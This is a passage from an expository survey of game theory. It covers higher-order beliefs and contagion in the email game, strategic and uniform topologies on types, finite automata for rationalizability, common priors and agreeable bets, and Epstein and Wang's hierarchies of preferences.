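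Many readers find it hard to believe that sensible people would hold back after 99 messages. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, agrees that coordinating can be rational in such situations and faults the model, particularly its assumption that the players have common knowledge of their rationality. The elimination relies heavily on this assumption. Attacking is not eliminated for type 99 until the hundredth round, so ruling it out for Ann requires her to have 99-fold belief in rationality. If she has only ten-fold belief, attacking can still be a best reply for her.

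### How a high-order belief spreads

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the same thing can happen in every finite game that meets a richness assumption. The assumption is that, for each choice of each player, S contains a case in which that choice is strictly better than the player's other choices, whatever the opponents do. In such a game, if a choice is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then some sequence of types from other finite type spaces converges to that type in the product topology, and each type in the sequence has that choice as its only rationalizable one. Rationalizability here means interim correlated rationalizability, which depends only on a type's hierarchy.

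The assumption holds if S contains all utility functions with values between 0 and 1, as in Mertens and Zamir's construction. It fails in the auction with values 4 and 8, because neither value makes a bid of 6 better than a bid of 2 in every case. A value of 12 would, because a bid of 6 would then earn 6 against a bid of 2 and 3 against a bid of 6, while a bid of 2 would earn 5 and 0 against the same bids.

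Suppose both values are 8 and this is common certainty, so that bids of 2 and 6 are both rationalizable. An analyst can make 6 Ann's only rationalizable bid by changing her eleventh-order belief and keeping the first ten orders the same. Ann is still certain that Bob's value is 8, certain that he is certain hers is 8, and so on, but at the eleventh order one player is certain that the other's value is 12. A player with value 12 bids 6. A player who is certain of facing that rival does best to bid 6 too, as does a player who is certain of facing this second player, and so on back to Ann. If the eleventh-order belief is instead that the value is 4, the same reasoning makes her bid 2.

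Game theorists call this spread from one type to the next contagion. The general proof also covers players who are uncertain. Suppose a choice c is the only best reply to a belief p about S and the opponent's choice. For each choice d of the opponent, the richness assumption provides a type that is certain d is strictly best, and so must choose d. The analyst builds a new type that assigns to each s in S, together with the type that must choose d, the probability that p assigns to s and d. The new type's belief about S and the opponent's choice must then be p, so it has to choose c. Its first-order belief is the same as before, because only its beliefs about the opponent's beliefs have changed. The analyst can use types built this way as the opponents in the next step, which moves the change up by one order, and can repeat this as often as necessary. If c is only tied for best at the start,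 a small extra probability on the cases in which c is strictly best breaks the tie.

The types with a single rationalizable choice for each player form an open and dense set. The set is dense because every type has such types arbitrarily close to it, and open because a small enough change in the beliefs of a type in the set leaves its choice unchanged. A finite type with several rationalizable choices lies on the boundary between regions, each with a different one of these choices as its only rationalizable choice. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not prove that types with several rationalizable choices are rare, since an open and dense set can be small by other measures.

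Economists often narrow their predictions with refinements, which are extra criteria that an equilibrium must meet. One refinement selects the equilibrium that is best for all players, which in the attack game with θ = 0.4 is for both to attack. Weinstein and Yildiz consider an analyst who can measure beliefs only up to some finite order and with small errors. A refinement's prediction holds in every type space that fits such measurements only if it already holds for all rationalizable choices, so the refinement adds nothing that the analyst can rely on. *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* (Weinstein and Yildiz) extends the argument to repeated games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone, there are slightly perturbed types for which those payoffs are the only rationalizable ones.

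### Which perturbations to worry about

The theorem is less troubling if the analyst can rule out some of the perturbations. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects that the richness assumption relaxes every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings. Suppose it is common certainty in the auction that each value is 4 or 8. Every bidder can then justify a bid of 2 by expecting the rival to bid 2, so that bid remains rationalizable whatever the bidders believe about each other's beliefs. Contagion can still eliminate the bid of 6, but it cannot make 6 the only rationalizable bid.

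It also helps to know how the players came by their beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz restrict their conclusion to situations without an earlier stage at which players received signals from a known distribution. Suppose an analyst gives probability 1/3 to common certainty of θ = 0.4 and 1/3 to each of the two versions of the mail game, and then learns that Ann's first ten orders of belief all fit θ = 0.4. In either mail game, Ann reaches such a type only once in 2,048 plays. The analyst should therefore give common certainty a probability of about 99.9 percent, and can use a refinement for that case with some confidence.

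Evidence of this kind is often missing, and small noise can lead to different choices depending on its form. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied a version of the attack game in which each player observes θ with a small private error. They found that a player attacks if the observed value is above 1/2 and holds back if it is below, and took this as a reason to select one equilibrium over the other. But Weinstein and Yildiz cite an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also see a public signal about θ. For any θ between 0 and 1, a high enough public signal makes everyone attack and a low enough one makes everyone hold back, even though the private signals are far more accurate.

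### Measuring closeness by behaviour

Another response, by Dekel and colleagues, is to define a *strategic topology*, in which types are close if they behave similarly in games. They call a choice ε-rationalizable if it survives when players may keep any choice within ε of the best. For each type, game and choice, they find the smallest ε for which the choice is ε-rationalizable. A sequence of types converges to t if this number converges to its value for t, for every choice in every finite game with payoffs below a fixed bound.

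In the attack game, the smallest ε for attacking is 0 under common certainty of θ = 0.4. For every type from 1 upwards in the mail game with θ = −0.4 or 0.4, it is 4/15 (about 0.27), the loss calculated above. This value doesn't shrink as the number of messages grows, so these types don't converge to common certainty in the strategic topology.

This topology is stricter than the product topology, but finite types are still dense in it. For any type and any game, some finite type behaves almost identically. An analyst may therefore use a small type space, but matching the players' beliefs up to a high order isn't enough to justify it. Types with several rationalizable choices are also no longer borderline cases, because if each of these choices is better than the alternatives by some margin, all sufficiently close types have the same rationalizable choices.

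Dekel and colleagues didn't describe their topology in terms of beliefs, so an analyst couldn't tell from two hierarchies whether they were close. *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010) gives a partial description. It measures the distance between two types' beliefs at each order and takes the least upper bound of these distances. Types converge in this *uniform-weak topology* only if their beliefs at all orders converge together. In the mail game, type k's beliefs exactly match those of a player with common certainty for k orders. At the next order, type k gives probability 1/3 to something that player is sure of, so the distance between them never gets small.

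When the limit is common certainty of some θ, uniform-weak convergence is equivalent to an older condition due to Dov Monderer and Samet. A player has *common p-belief* in θ if the player assigns probability at least p to θ, assigns probability at least p to the event that θ is true and the other player assigns it probability at least p, and so on. A sequence of types converges uniformly to common certainty of θ exactly when the types have common p-belief in θ with p approaching 1 along the sequence.

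Suppose Ann has common 0.9-belief in θ = 0.4. She can expect Bob to attack whenever θ is 0.4 and he has common 0.9-belief in it too, which for her has probability at least 0.9. Even if θ is otherwise −0.4 and Bob holds back, attacking earns her at least

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 0.22,

so it remains rationalizable. In the mail game, no type has common p-belief in θ = 0.4 for any p above 1/3. A small doubt at every order does less harm here than complete certainty at 99 orders followed by a large doubt.

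Chen and colleagues prove that uniform-weak convergence always implies strategic convergence, and that the converse holds when the limit is a finite type. The converse fails in general, because some infinite types are limits of finite types in the strategic topology but not in the uniform-weak one.

The choice of a finite approximation depends greatly on the game. If behaviour has to converge at the same rate in all games, finite types are no longer dense. The closure of the set of finite types then contains no open set, so most types aren't near a finite one. A finite type space may therefore reproduce a player's behaviour well in one game and badly in another. This is a problem for designers of auctions and other institutions, who have to compare many games.

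### Players who may stop reasoning

Contagion also requires players to reason at every order and to have common belief that they all do. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, relax this assumption. They use the same attack game, with θ equal to −1 or 2. Suppose Ann thinks the two values are equally likely but has no beliefs about Bob's beliefs. She then can't rule out either choice for Bob. Attacking earns her 0.5 on average if he attacks and −0.5 if he doesn't, so both of her choices are rationalizable.

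Both of Ann's choices remain rationalizable after small changes in her beliefs, as long as her probability for θ = 2 stays between 1/3 and 2/3. She has no higher-order beliefs that an analyst could perturb. If Bob thinks Ann is like this, and he has similar beliefs about θ himself, he can't rule out either of her choices, so both of his choices are rationalizable too.

Heifetz and Kets extend this reasoning to players with infinite depth. In almost all games of the class that Carlsson and van Damme studied, some of these players have several rationalizable choices even though they almost have common belief that everyone's depth is infinite. All players with nearby beliefs also have several rationalizable choices. This multiplicity spreads along a chain that starts with players of finite depth, much as a unique choice spreads from players with a dominant choice in Weinstein and Yildiz's proof.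 Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem still holds under its own assumptions, and some types still have a unique choice. But an analyst who can't rule out a slight doubt about the players' depth has no reason to treat multiple rationalizable choices as a knife-edge case.

### One space for one game

The universal type space keeps every difference between hierarchies that could matter in some game. Gossner and Veiel instead fix one finite game and discard everything that doesn't affect rationalizability in it. For each type, they record which choices survive each round of elimination. The set of surviving choices never grows, and a player with m choices can lose choices at most m − 1 times, so there are only countably many possible sequences of these sets.

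The sequences form what Gossner and Veiel call a *Strategic Type Space*. To define it, they consider all ways of giving each type a reduced description that depends only on the type's belief about S and the others' descriptions, and that determines the surviving choices after every round. The universal type space is one such reduction. They prove that exactly one reduction is smallest, up to relabelling, meaning that each of the others maps onto it in exactly one way. Several beliefs can belong to the same reduced type, unlike in an ordinary type space.

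Their main theorem is that a finite automaton generates each player's sequences. The automaton is a diagram with finitely many nodes, each labelled with a set of choices, and arrows showing which node can come next. Following the arrows from the starting node and reading off the labels gives exactly the possible sequences. Finitely many nodes are enough because the sets can shrink only a few times. The time between two changes can be arbitrarily long, but its length affects what can happen next in only finitely many ways.

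One of their examples has a good state and a bad state, with these utilities for both players:

| Own choice and state | Other chooses a | Other chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| a in the good state | 1 | 0 |
| b in the good state | 0 | 1 |
| a in the bad state | −1 | 0 |
| b in the bad state | 0 | 1 |

Choice b always survives, because it is best in both states if the other player chooses b. Choice a is better than b by 1 if the state is good and the other player chooses a, and worse by 1 in every other case. The most favourable forecast for a is therefore that the other player chooses a in the good state whenever a has survived for that player. Choice a thus survives a round for Ann exactly when she gives probability at least 1/2 to the event that the state is good and a has survived all earlier rounds for Bob.

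The automaton has two nodes. A player starts at the node {a, b} and can either stay there or move permanently to the node {b}. A type therefore reduces to the round in which it loses a, if it ever does. This can be any round. A type that is certain the state is bad loses a in round 1. A type that is certain the state is good and the other player is of that first type loses a in round 2, and so on. A type with common certainty of the good state never loses a. The attack game with θ = −0.4 or 0.4 has the same automaton, with attacking in place of a. In the mail game, type 99 loses attacking in round 100, which distinguishes it from the type with common certainty, although the two types' first 99 orders of belief agree.

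An automaton sometimes needs several nodes with the same label. In a second example, the good state is as before, but in the bad state b is dominant for Ann and a is dominant for Bob. In round 1, Ann can therefore be left with only b, and Bob with only a. In round 2, Ann can lose a choice only because some types of Bob were reduced to a in round 1, and matching them leaves her with a. If she loses a choice in round 3, she is again left with b. Her automaton has two nodes labelled {a, b}, one before odd rounds and one before even rounds.

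*Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) shows that recording only the choices that survive elimination loses too much information. In its version of the mail game, every type ends up with b alone. If each player learns only this final set, nobody learns anything about the state. Since the bad state has a probability below 1/2, a becomes rationalizable again. The record therefore has to include the order in which types lose choices, because the elimination depends on that order.

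Even the full sequences don't always work as types in Harsanyi's sense, where each type has a single belief. Suppose Bob chooses x, y or z. Ann can choose a, which earns 1 unless Bob chooses z, or b, which earns 1 unless he chooses y, or c, which always earns 2/3. One type of Ann is certain that x and y have survived for Bob, and another is certain that x and z have. For both types, a and b are each a best reply to some forecast, and c never is. If an analyst merges the two types and averages their beliefs, Ann can expect y in the first case and z in the second. Then a and b each earn 1/2, so c becomes the best choice. Gossner and Veiel prevent this by adding tags that keep such beliefs separate. Countably many tagged sequences are enough for every finite game with a common prior, and games with two choices per player need no tags.

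Their companion paper also covers finite type spaces. The mail game produces infinitely many sequences, so no finite type space can reproduce them all exactly. But for any one finite game, finite type spaces with a common prior come arbitrarily close to the joint probabilities of the states and the players' final sets of choices.

A sequence built for one game can leave out beliefs that matter in another. In the example with the good and bad states, one type has common certainty of the good state. Another gives that state probability 0.8 and has common certainty that both players do. The two types have the same sequence, because a is never eliminated for either. But if both are offered a ticket that costs 0.9 and pays 1 in the good state, only the first should buy it. To analyze this new game, the analyst has to go back to the types' beliefs and build a new space. A designer who is still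 choosing the rules of an auction needs those beliefs from the start.

The automaton also depends on using interim correlated rationalizability and on S and the sets of choices being finite. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether finitely many descriptions per round are enough for the version of rationalizability that doesn't let an opponent's choice vary with the state. With a continuum of possible bids, there may be infinitely many nodes even if we keep only the highest and lowest surviving bids.

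## Hierarchies that come from a common prior

The mail game has a common prior, as do most applied models of incomplete information. The universal type space doesn't require one, because nothing in its construction connects Ann's beliefs with Bob's.

Suppose a painting is either genuine or a copy, and it is common certainty that Ann gives a copy probability 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3. A type space with one type for each player represents these hierarchies. They have no common prior, because conditioning a prior on a player's only type leaves it unchanged, so the prior would have to give a copy probability both 2/3 and 1/3.

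### Consistent states

Mertens and Zamir call a probability measure P over states of the world consistent if averaging any player's beliefs, weighted by P, gives P again. With finitely many states, this means that

P(A) = Σ P(y) · bᵢ(y)(A)

for every event A and every player i, where bᵢ(y) is player i's belief in state y and the sum runs over all states. They prove that each type's belief is then P conditional on that type, whenever the type has positive probability. A state is consistent if some such P gives it positive probability.

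In the auction, suppose each bidder has one type for each value, 4 or 8. Ann thinks Bob's two values are equally likely whatever her own value is, and a low-value Bob thinks the same about hers. In the pairs below, Ann's value comes first. A common prior must give (4, 4) and (4, 8) the same probability to match a low-value Ann's belief, (4, 4) and (8, 4) the same probability to match a low-value Bob's, and (8, 4) and (8, 8) the same probability to match a high-value Ann's. All four pairs therefore have probability 1/4, so a high-value Bob must also think Ann's values are equally likely. If he instead thinks her value is 4 with probability 0.6, no common prior exists.

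Mertens and Zamir derive the general condition for a common prior when there are two players with two types each. The condition is a single equation in four probabilities, so three of them determine the fourth, and most choices of the four do not satisfy it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), which represents games as influence diagrams, does not assume a common prior because that would exclude so many hierarchies.

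### A common prior for two of four types

Suppose P is a common prior for the beliefs in Siniscalchi's table, in which Ann's types are t₁ and t₁′ and Bob's are t₂ and t₂′.

1. Type t₁′ is certain that Bob's type is t₂′, so P(t₁′, t₂) = 0.
2. Type t₂ gives t₁ and t₁′ probability 1/2 each, so P(t₁′, t₂) = P(t₂)/2. By step 1, P(t₂) = 0.
3. Type t₁ is certain that Bob's type is t₂, so P(t₁) = P(t₁, t₂). This can't exceed P(t₂), so P(t₁) = 0.
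4. All the probability is therefore on the pair t₁′ and t₂′. The belief of t₂′ requires Ann's utility function to be b, and the belief of t₁′ splits the probability between Bob's, with 0.3 on a and 0.7 on b.

Conditioning this measure on t₁′ or t₂′ gives that type's belief, so it is a common prior, and it is the only one. It gives t₁ and t₂ probability 0, so it can't be conditioned on them and doesn't restrict their beliefs. For this reason, *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) uses a stricter definition, which requires the prior to give every type positive probability. The full table has a common prior only under Mertens and Zamir's definition, while the pair t₁′ and t₂′ has one under both.

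### How players can test for consistency

Mertens and Zamir claim that players can find out from their own beliefs alone whether their situation is consistent. In the finite case, Ann lists the states she considers possible, adds the states that the types in them consider possible, and continues until the list stops growing. She then looks for a common prior that gives every listed state positive probability. There is at most one, because a type that considers two states possible determines the ratio of their prior probabilities.

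| Player's type | Types on the list | Does a common prior exist? |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ or t₂ | t₁, t₁′, t₂, t₂′ | No |
| t₁′ or t₂′ | t₁′, t₂′ | Yes |

If Ann finds no common prior, she can reject consistency with no risk of error. If she finds one, she is wrong only if she gives the actual state probability 0. For example, suppose her type is t₁′ and Bob's is t₂. She concludes that their beliefs come from a common prior, and he correctly concludes that they don't. She is certain that she is right because she is certain that his type is t₂′.

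In one of Mertens and Zamir's examples, both players find the same common prior, but both are wrong because each is certain of the other's type and mistaken about it. Mertens and Zamir rule out such cases by assuming that each player gives positive probability to the actual state. It is then common knowledge whether the state is consistent and, if so, what the prior is. The players work this out from their beliefs about one another and need no beliefs about how the state came about.

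### Agreement and betting

A common prior limits how far players can disagree openly. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for a copy is q and Bob's is r, then q = r, even if they have quite different information. Ann's types divide the set of all states that this common knowledge leaves open into parts. Conditional on each part, the prior probability of a copy is q, so it is also q conditional on the whole set. Bob's types divide the same set in another way, and the same argument shows that the probability conditional on the whole set is r.

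The conclusion changes only gradually if common knowledge is slightly imperfect. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe an extension by Monderer, Samet and Neeman in which the two probabilities must be close if there is common p-belief with p near 1. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a similar bound for another weakening of common knowledge, which also covers players who know only the ranges in which each other's probabilities lie.

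Equal probabilities follow from a common prior but don't guarantee one. For an exact test, theorists use bets, which are payments between the players that depend on the state and always add up to zero. A bet is agreeable if every type of every player expects to gain from it. *Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) credits Morris, Samet and Feinberg with the result that a finite type space has a common prior if and only if it has no agreeable bet.

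The auction in which a high-value Bob gives Ann's value of 4 probability 0.6 has no common prior, so an agreeable bet must exist. These payments from Bob to Ann are one:

| | Bob's value is 4 | Bob's value is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's value is 4 | 10 | −9 |
| Ann's value is 8 | −11 | 12 |

Ann expects to gain 0.5 whichever value she has. Bob expects to gain (−10 + 11)/2 = 0.5 if his value is 4, and 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 12 = 0.6 if it is 8. An outsider could arrange the bet, charge each of them 0.25, and make a guaranteed profit of 0.5. Lehrer and Samet show that an outsider can exploit the players this way exactly when an agreeable bet exists.

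With a common prior, such a bet is impossible. The average of Ann's expected gains over her types, weighted by the prior, is her expected gain under the prior. The same is true of Bob, and the two gains under the prior add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. Conversely, the priors that fit Ann's beliefs are the weighted averages of her types' beliefs, so they form a convex set, as do the priors that fit Bob's. If the two sets have no member in common, a plane separates them, and its coefficients give the payments of an agreeable bet. Hellman (2013), in *Countable spaces and common priors*, replaces this step with an algorithm that constructs either a common prior or an agreeable bet.

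Siniscalchi's table has a common prior, so it has no agreeable bet. It does have what Stephen Morris called an acceptable bet, in which no type expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. For example, suppose Bob pays Ann 1 if their types are t₁ and t₂, and Ann pays Bob 2 if they are t₁′ and t₂. Type t₁ expects to gain 1, type t₂ expects to gain −1/2 + 2/2 = 1/2, and the other two types expect 0. Morris proved that a finite type space has no acceptable bet exactly when some common prior gives every type positive probability, as Lipman's definition requires.

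### What a common prior implies at finite orders

An analyst who could measure only finitely many orders of belief would struggle to detect the absence of a common prior. Lipman shows this with the disagreement over whether the painting is a copy. Suppose Ann owns the painting, which is worth 4 to either player if it is a copy and 8 if it is genuine. Ann thinks it is a copy with probability 2/3, so she values it at about 5.33. Bob thinks the probability is 1/3, so he values it at about 6.67. It is then common knowledge that both would gain from a sale at 6, and this common knowledge is impossible with a common prior.

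Lipman imitates these beliefs by splitting each state into several equally likely versions. With four versions c₁ to c₄ of the copy and four versions g₁ to g₄ of the genuine painting, each has prior probability 1/8. The players can't tell apart the states within each of these groups:

| Player | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Ann | {c₁, c₂, g₁}, {c₃, c₄, g₂}, {g₃, g₄} |
| Bob | {c₁, g₁, g₂}, {c₂, g₃, g₄}, {c₃, c₄} |

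In state c₁, Ann's group contains two copies and one genuine painting, so she assigns probability 2/3 to a copy. Bob assigns probability 1/3. He does so in all three states that Ann considers possible, so she is certain of his probability. Likewise, he is certain of hers. The first two orders of belief are therefore the same as in the original disagreement.

The difference appears at the third order. Ann gives probability 1/3 to c₂, where Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she is certain the painting is genuine and so wouldn't sell at 6. Each doubling of the number of versions makes one more order match. With 1,024 versions of each state, the first ten orders match, and at each of these orders the players are certain that a sale would benefit both.

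Lipman proved that the only implication of a common prior for finite orders of belief in finite models is that no player gives positive probability to an event that another player gives probability 0. If this condition is common knowledge, then for any finite order, some finite model with a common prior reproduces the players' beliefs up to that order.

Type t₁ in Siniscalchi's table violates the condition. Ann is certain that Bob gives probability 1/2 to her utility function being b. She is also certain that he gives probability 1/2 to her being certain that he is certain it is b. She therefore thinks he allows for her being certain of something false about him. Her first four orders of belief are enough to show this. Even so, this would not count against a common prior under Mertens and Zamir's definition, since t₁ could have prior probability 0. Lipman (2010), in *Finite order implications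 of common priors in infinite models*, notes that their definition has virtually no implications for finite orders. Lipman also finds that countable models must meet one further condition, that the players' probabilities for states far out in the list approach zero at the same rate.

Hierarchies with a common prior are dense in the universal type space under the product topology, although most finite tables of beliefs have no common prior. A small change in the probabilities usually destroys a common prior, but adding types can restore one without changing the lower orders of belief much. Lipman warns against concluding that hierarchies without a common prior are unimportant, because behaviour isn't continuous in this topology. The complete hierarchy determines whether a common prior exists. So if a result about a single state needs a common prior, it must depend on infinitely many orders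 of belief.

### Bets with infinitely many states

The exact match between common priors and bets fails in some infinite type spaces. Hellman gives an example with states 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ann recognizes state 0 but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while Bob can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Each thinks the two states in a pair are equally likely. A common prior would have to give all states the same probability, but infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1. Giving every state weight 1 produces the right odds within each pair, and theorists call such a measure an improper prior.

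An agreeable bet exists here. Bob pays Ann 1 in state 0, Ann pays Bob 1.5 in state 1, Bob pays Ann 1.75 in state 2, Ann pays Bob 1.875 in state 3, and so on, with every amount below 2. Each player gains on average in each of their own pairs of states, because they receive the larger of the two amounts.

Feinberg gives an example in which there is still no common prior, but no such bet exists. In some of her pairs, Ann thinks the lower state is twice as likely as the higher one. At each of these pairs, the payment must more than double for her to expect a gain, so the payments grow without limit. The weights in the improper prior halve at the same pairs, but these pairs get further and further apart, so the total weight is still infinite.

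The payments in a bet must be bounded, because otherwise the theorem would also fail in the other direction. Hellman shows that players whose common prior gives successive states probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can find an agreeable bet whose payments more than double from each state to the next.

Lehrer and Samet found exact conditions for countable type spaces. They call a measure a common ε-prior if, for every player, it lies within ε of some prior that fits that player's beliefs.

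| Beliefs | Bets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A common prior exists | For some player in some state, the possible gain shrinks to 0 as the losses that players will accept do | Prior of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … |
| As ε shrinks, common ε-priors can give some type a probability that shrinks infinitely more slowly than ε | No agreeable bet exists | Feinberg's |
| A common ε-prior exists for every ε > 0 | No agreeable bet gives every type more than some fixed positive amount | Equal odds in every pair |

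In each row, the conditions on beliefs and on bets are equivalent, and they imply the conditions in the next row. In finite type spaces, the conditions in all three rows are equivalent to the existence of a common prior.

Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, look for a condition that matches acceptable bets in any infinite type space. In a finite one, suppose a common prior gives every type positive probability. It is then a weighted average of the beliefs t₁, t₂, … of Ann's types and also of the beliefs r₁, r₂, … of Bob's, with positive weights αₖ and βₘ. One can therefore solve for the belief of any single type, for example

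t₁ = (Σ βₘrₘ − Σ αₖtₖ)/α₁,

where the second sum leaves out t₁. Hellman and Pintér keep this relation between the beliefs and drop the prior. For two players, beliefs are *strongly consistent* if every type's belief is a limit of such combinations, with positive multiples of the other player's beliefs and negative multiples of the player's own remaining ones. They prove that every type space either has strongly consistent beliefs or has an acceptable bet, but never both. The result also holds for finitely additive beliefs.

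They then take uncountably many copies of Hellman's chain of states and, separately, the same number of copies of Feinberg's. The events are the countable sets of states and their complements. In both cases, the only common prior gives every countable set probability 0. With Hellman's equal odds, the players have an acceptable bet that alternately pays 1 and −1 along one chain. It is acceptable because Ann gains 1 in state 0 of that chain and no other type expects a gain or loss. With Feinberg's odds, they have no acceptable bet. Since the common prior is the same in both cases, it can't be the reason the beliefs in one of them are strongly consistent.

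Hellman and Pintér conclude that "consistency of beliefs" is a better term than "common prior". Their examples are extreme because the prior gives each type probability 0, so we learn nothing from it about any of them. Feinberg proved that agreeable bets still characterize an ordinary common prior in a compact type space with continuous payments.

### The dispute over the assumption

The case for common priors goes back to Harsanyi. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes the "Harsányi Doctrine" as the view that people without any information would assign the same probabilities, so all differences in their probabilities come from what they have learned since. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, built on this view. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device privately recommends a choice to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring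 it. Aumann argued that Bayesian rational players will behave as if they were in such an equilibrium. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this argument relies on a common prior.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that this argument fails under either reading of the model. If the states only represent the players' present hierarchies, the players never held the prior at an earlier stage, and Gul concluded that neither the assumption nor Aumann's result then has a clear meaning. If the players did start from a prior, the assumption has a meaning, but Gul called this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". He also found it problematic that players would have beliefs about their own actions.

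Aumann answered the same year in *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul*. He maintained that the assumption expresses the idea that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. This explains why someone might assume a common prior, but an analyst who has only the hierarchies still needs to know what the assumption implies about them.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996) addressed this problem in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* by characterizing versions of the assumption that apply to a single state. According to Lipman, their results and Feinberg's show that a common prior is equivalent to the absence of common knowledge of disagreement, including disagreement about expected values. That condition concerns only the players' current beliefs, so the assumption has a meaning even if the earlier stage is a fiction, as Gul rightly said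 it may be.

Whether people's beliefs meet the condition is a separate question. The argument that the same information should produce the same beliefs is hard to apply to Ann and Bob if they never had the same information. Lipman also sees a tension with Savage's theory, in which probabilities are part of a representation of a person's preferences. Economists let tastes differ without limit, and it isn't obvious why probabilities should match across people. The threat of exploitation doesn't settle the question either. An outsider can take money from Ann and Bob together, but each expects to profit at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to change their beliefs.

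Mertens and Zamir give the common prior a smaller role than Harsanyi did. They don't claim that players should believe in it, and use it only as a convenient way to find the equilibria that the players' own beliefs already define. Selten's version of the game, which treats every type as a separate player, has the same equilibria and doesn't require a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives conditions under which equilibria exist in infinite games without a common prior. An analyst can therefore find equilibria from the players' beliefs alone, but needs the common prior to rule out trade between people who openly disagree.

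## Hierarchies of preferences instead of beliefs

Results about common priors assume that each player has definite probabilities. An analyst who observes only a player's choices may be unable to identify these probabilities, because the player may care more about the result in some states than in others.

Suppose Ann owns a painting that is either genuine or a copy, and she can choose between tickets whose prizes depend on which it is. She thinks the two cases are equally likely. But if the painting is genuine, she would spend the prize on restoring it, and this doubles the prize's utility. Let a ticket's prize have utility a (before doubling) if the painting is genuine, and b if it is a copy. Her expected utility is

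1/2 · 2a + 1/2 · b = a + b/2.

Now suppose she gives the genuine case probability 2/3 and nothing doubles her utility there. Her expected utility is

2/3 · a + 1/3 · b = 2/3 · (a + b/2).

The second amount is always two thirds of the first, so Ann ranks all tickets the same way under both descriptions. For example, a ticket worth 10 if the painting is genuine gives her 10 under the first description and about 6.67 under the second. A ticket worth 15 if it is a copy gives her 7.5 and 5. If we raise the 15 to 20, she is indifferent between the two tickets under both descriptions.

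Ann's choices depend only on the product of each state's probability and its utility scale. By varying the scales, an analyst can therefore attribute to her any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Her choices still show which states she gives probability 0, provided she is never completely indifferent to what happens in a state. Theorists usually assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, which here implies a probability of 2/3. Dekel and Siniscalchi note that the standard definitions of a game, a type space and rationality all include this assumption.

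The same problem affects beliefs about another player's utility. In the auction, suppose Ann gives probability 0.25 to Bob's value being 4, but cares twice as much about the result in that case, because losing to someone who barely wants the painting would annoy her. The two cases then have weights 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75. She bids exactly like someone who gives Bob's low value probability 0.4 and cares equally in both cases. Saying that she gives it probability 0.25 therefore assumes something about the scale of her own utility.

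The scale of Bob's utility causes a different difficulty. Halving all his utilities gives a new point in Mertens and Zamir's S without changing his choices. If one type of Ann is certain of the original utilities and another is certain of the halved ones, the two types have different hierarchies but expect the same behaviour from him.

### Preferences over acts

We can start with a player's preferences instead of splitting her attitude into belief and utility. In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Each of Ann's bids is an act, because its outcome depends on what Bob does, and we can predict her bid from her ranking of acts alone. Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, built a hierarchy in which such rankings replace probability measures.

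They also wanted to include players whose choices don't fit any probabilities. In the Ellsberg paradox, people prefer bets with known odds to bets with vague ones. Ann might prefer betting on a fair coin both to betting that the painting is genuine and to betting that it is a copy. If she gave the genuine case probability q and had the same utility scale in both cases, then q and 1 − q would both have to be below 1/2, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

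In Epstein and Wang's construction, outcomes are amounts between 0 and 1. A player's preferences must be complete and transitive, and meet four more conditions:

- For every act, there is exactly one certain amount that the player finds equally good.
- An act that pays at least as much as another in every state is at least as good.
- Every act has simple acts below it that come arbitrarily close to it in value. A simple act here has finitely many possible payments, and the states in which it pays at least a given amount form a closed set.
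- Each of these simple acts has others above it that come arbitrarily close in value, and for which the states with more than a given payment form an open set.

The last two are regularity conditions, similar to the definition of a regular measure. They ensure that preferences over well-behaved acts determine preferences over all other acts. They hold automatically if there are finitely many states. But even with two states there are infinitely many possible preferences over acts, so the conditions matter from the second order on.

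For example, Ann might value any act that depends on the painting at L + 0.4(H − L), where L and H are the act's lower and higher payments. A ticket that pays 1 if the painting is genuine is then worth 0.4 to her, as is one that pays 1 if it is a copy. These preferences meet all the conditions. The descriptions with and without doubling also meet the conditions if utility is proportional to the amount. The ticket that pays 1 if the painting is genuine is worth 2/3 under both descriptions, so they count as the same preferences.

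Ann's first-order preferences rank acts that depend on S. Her second-order preferences rank acts that depend on S and on Bob's first-order preferences, such as a ticket that pays 1 if Bob would value a bet on the painting at more than 0.5. A type is an infinite sequence of such preferences. It is coherent if each order agrees with the order below it on the acts that both rank.

As in Brandenburger and Dekel's construction, the players must also have common certainty of coherence. Certainty needs no probabilities, because we can say that Ann is certain of an event if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only outside it. Epstein and Wang prove that if S is compact and Hausdorff, these conditions give a compact set of types with

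T = Pref(S × T),

where Pref(X) is the set of preferences over acts on X that meet the conditions. Their proof uses a version of Kolmogorov's extension theorem for preferences.

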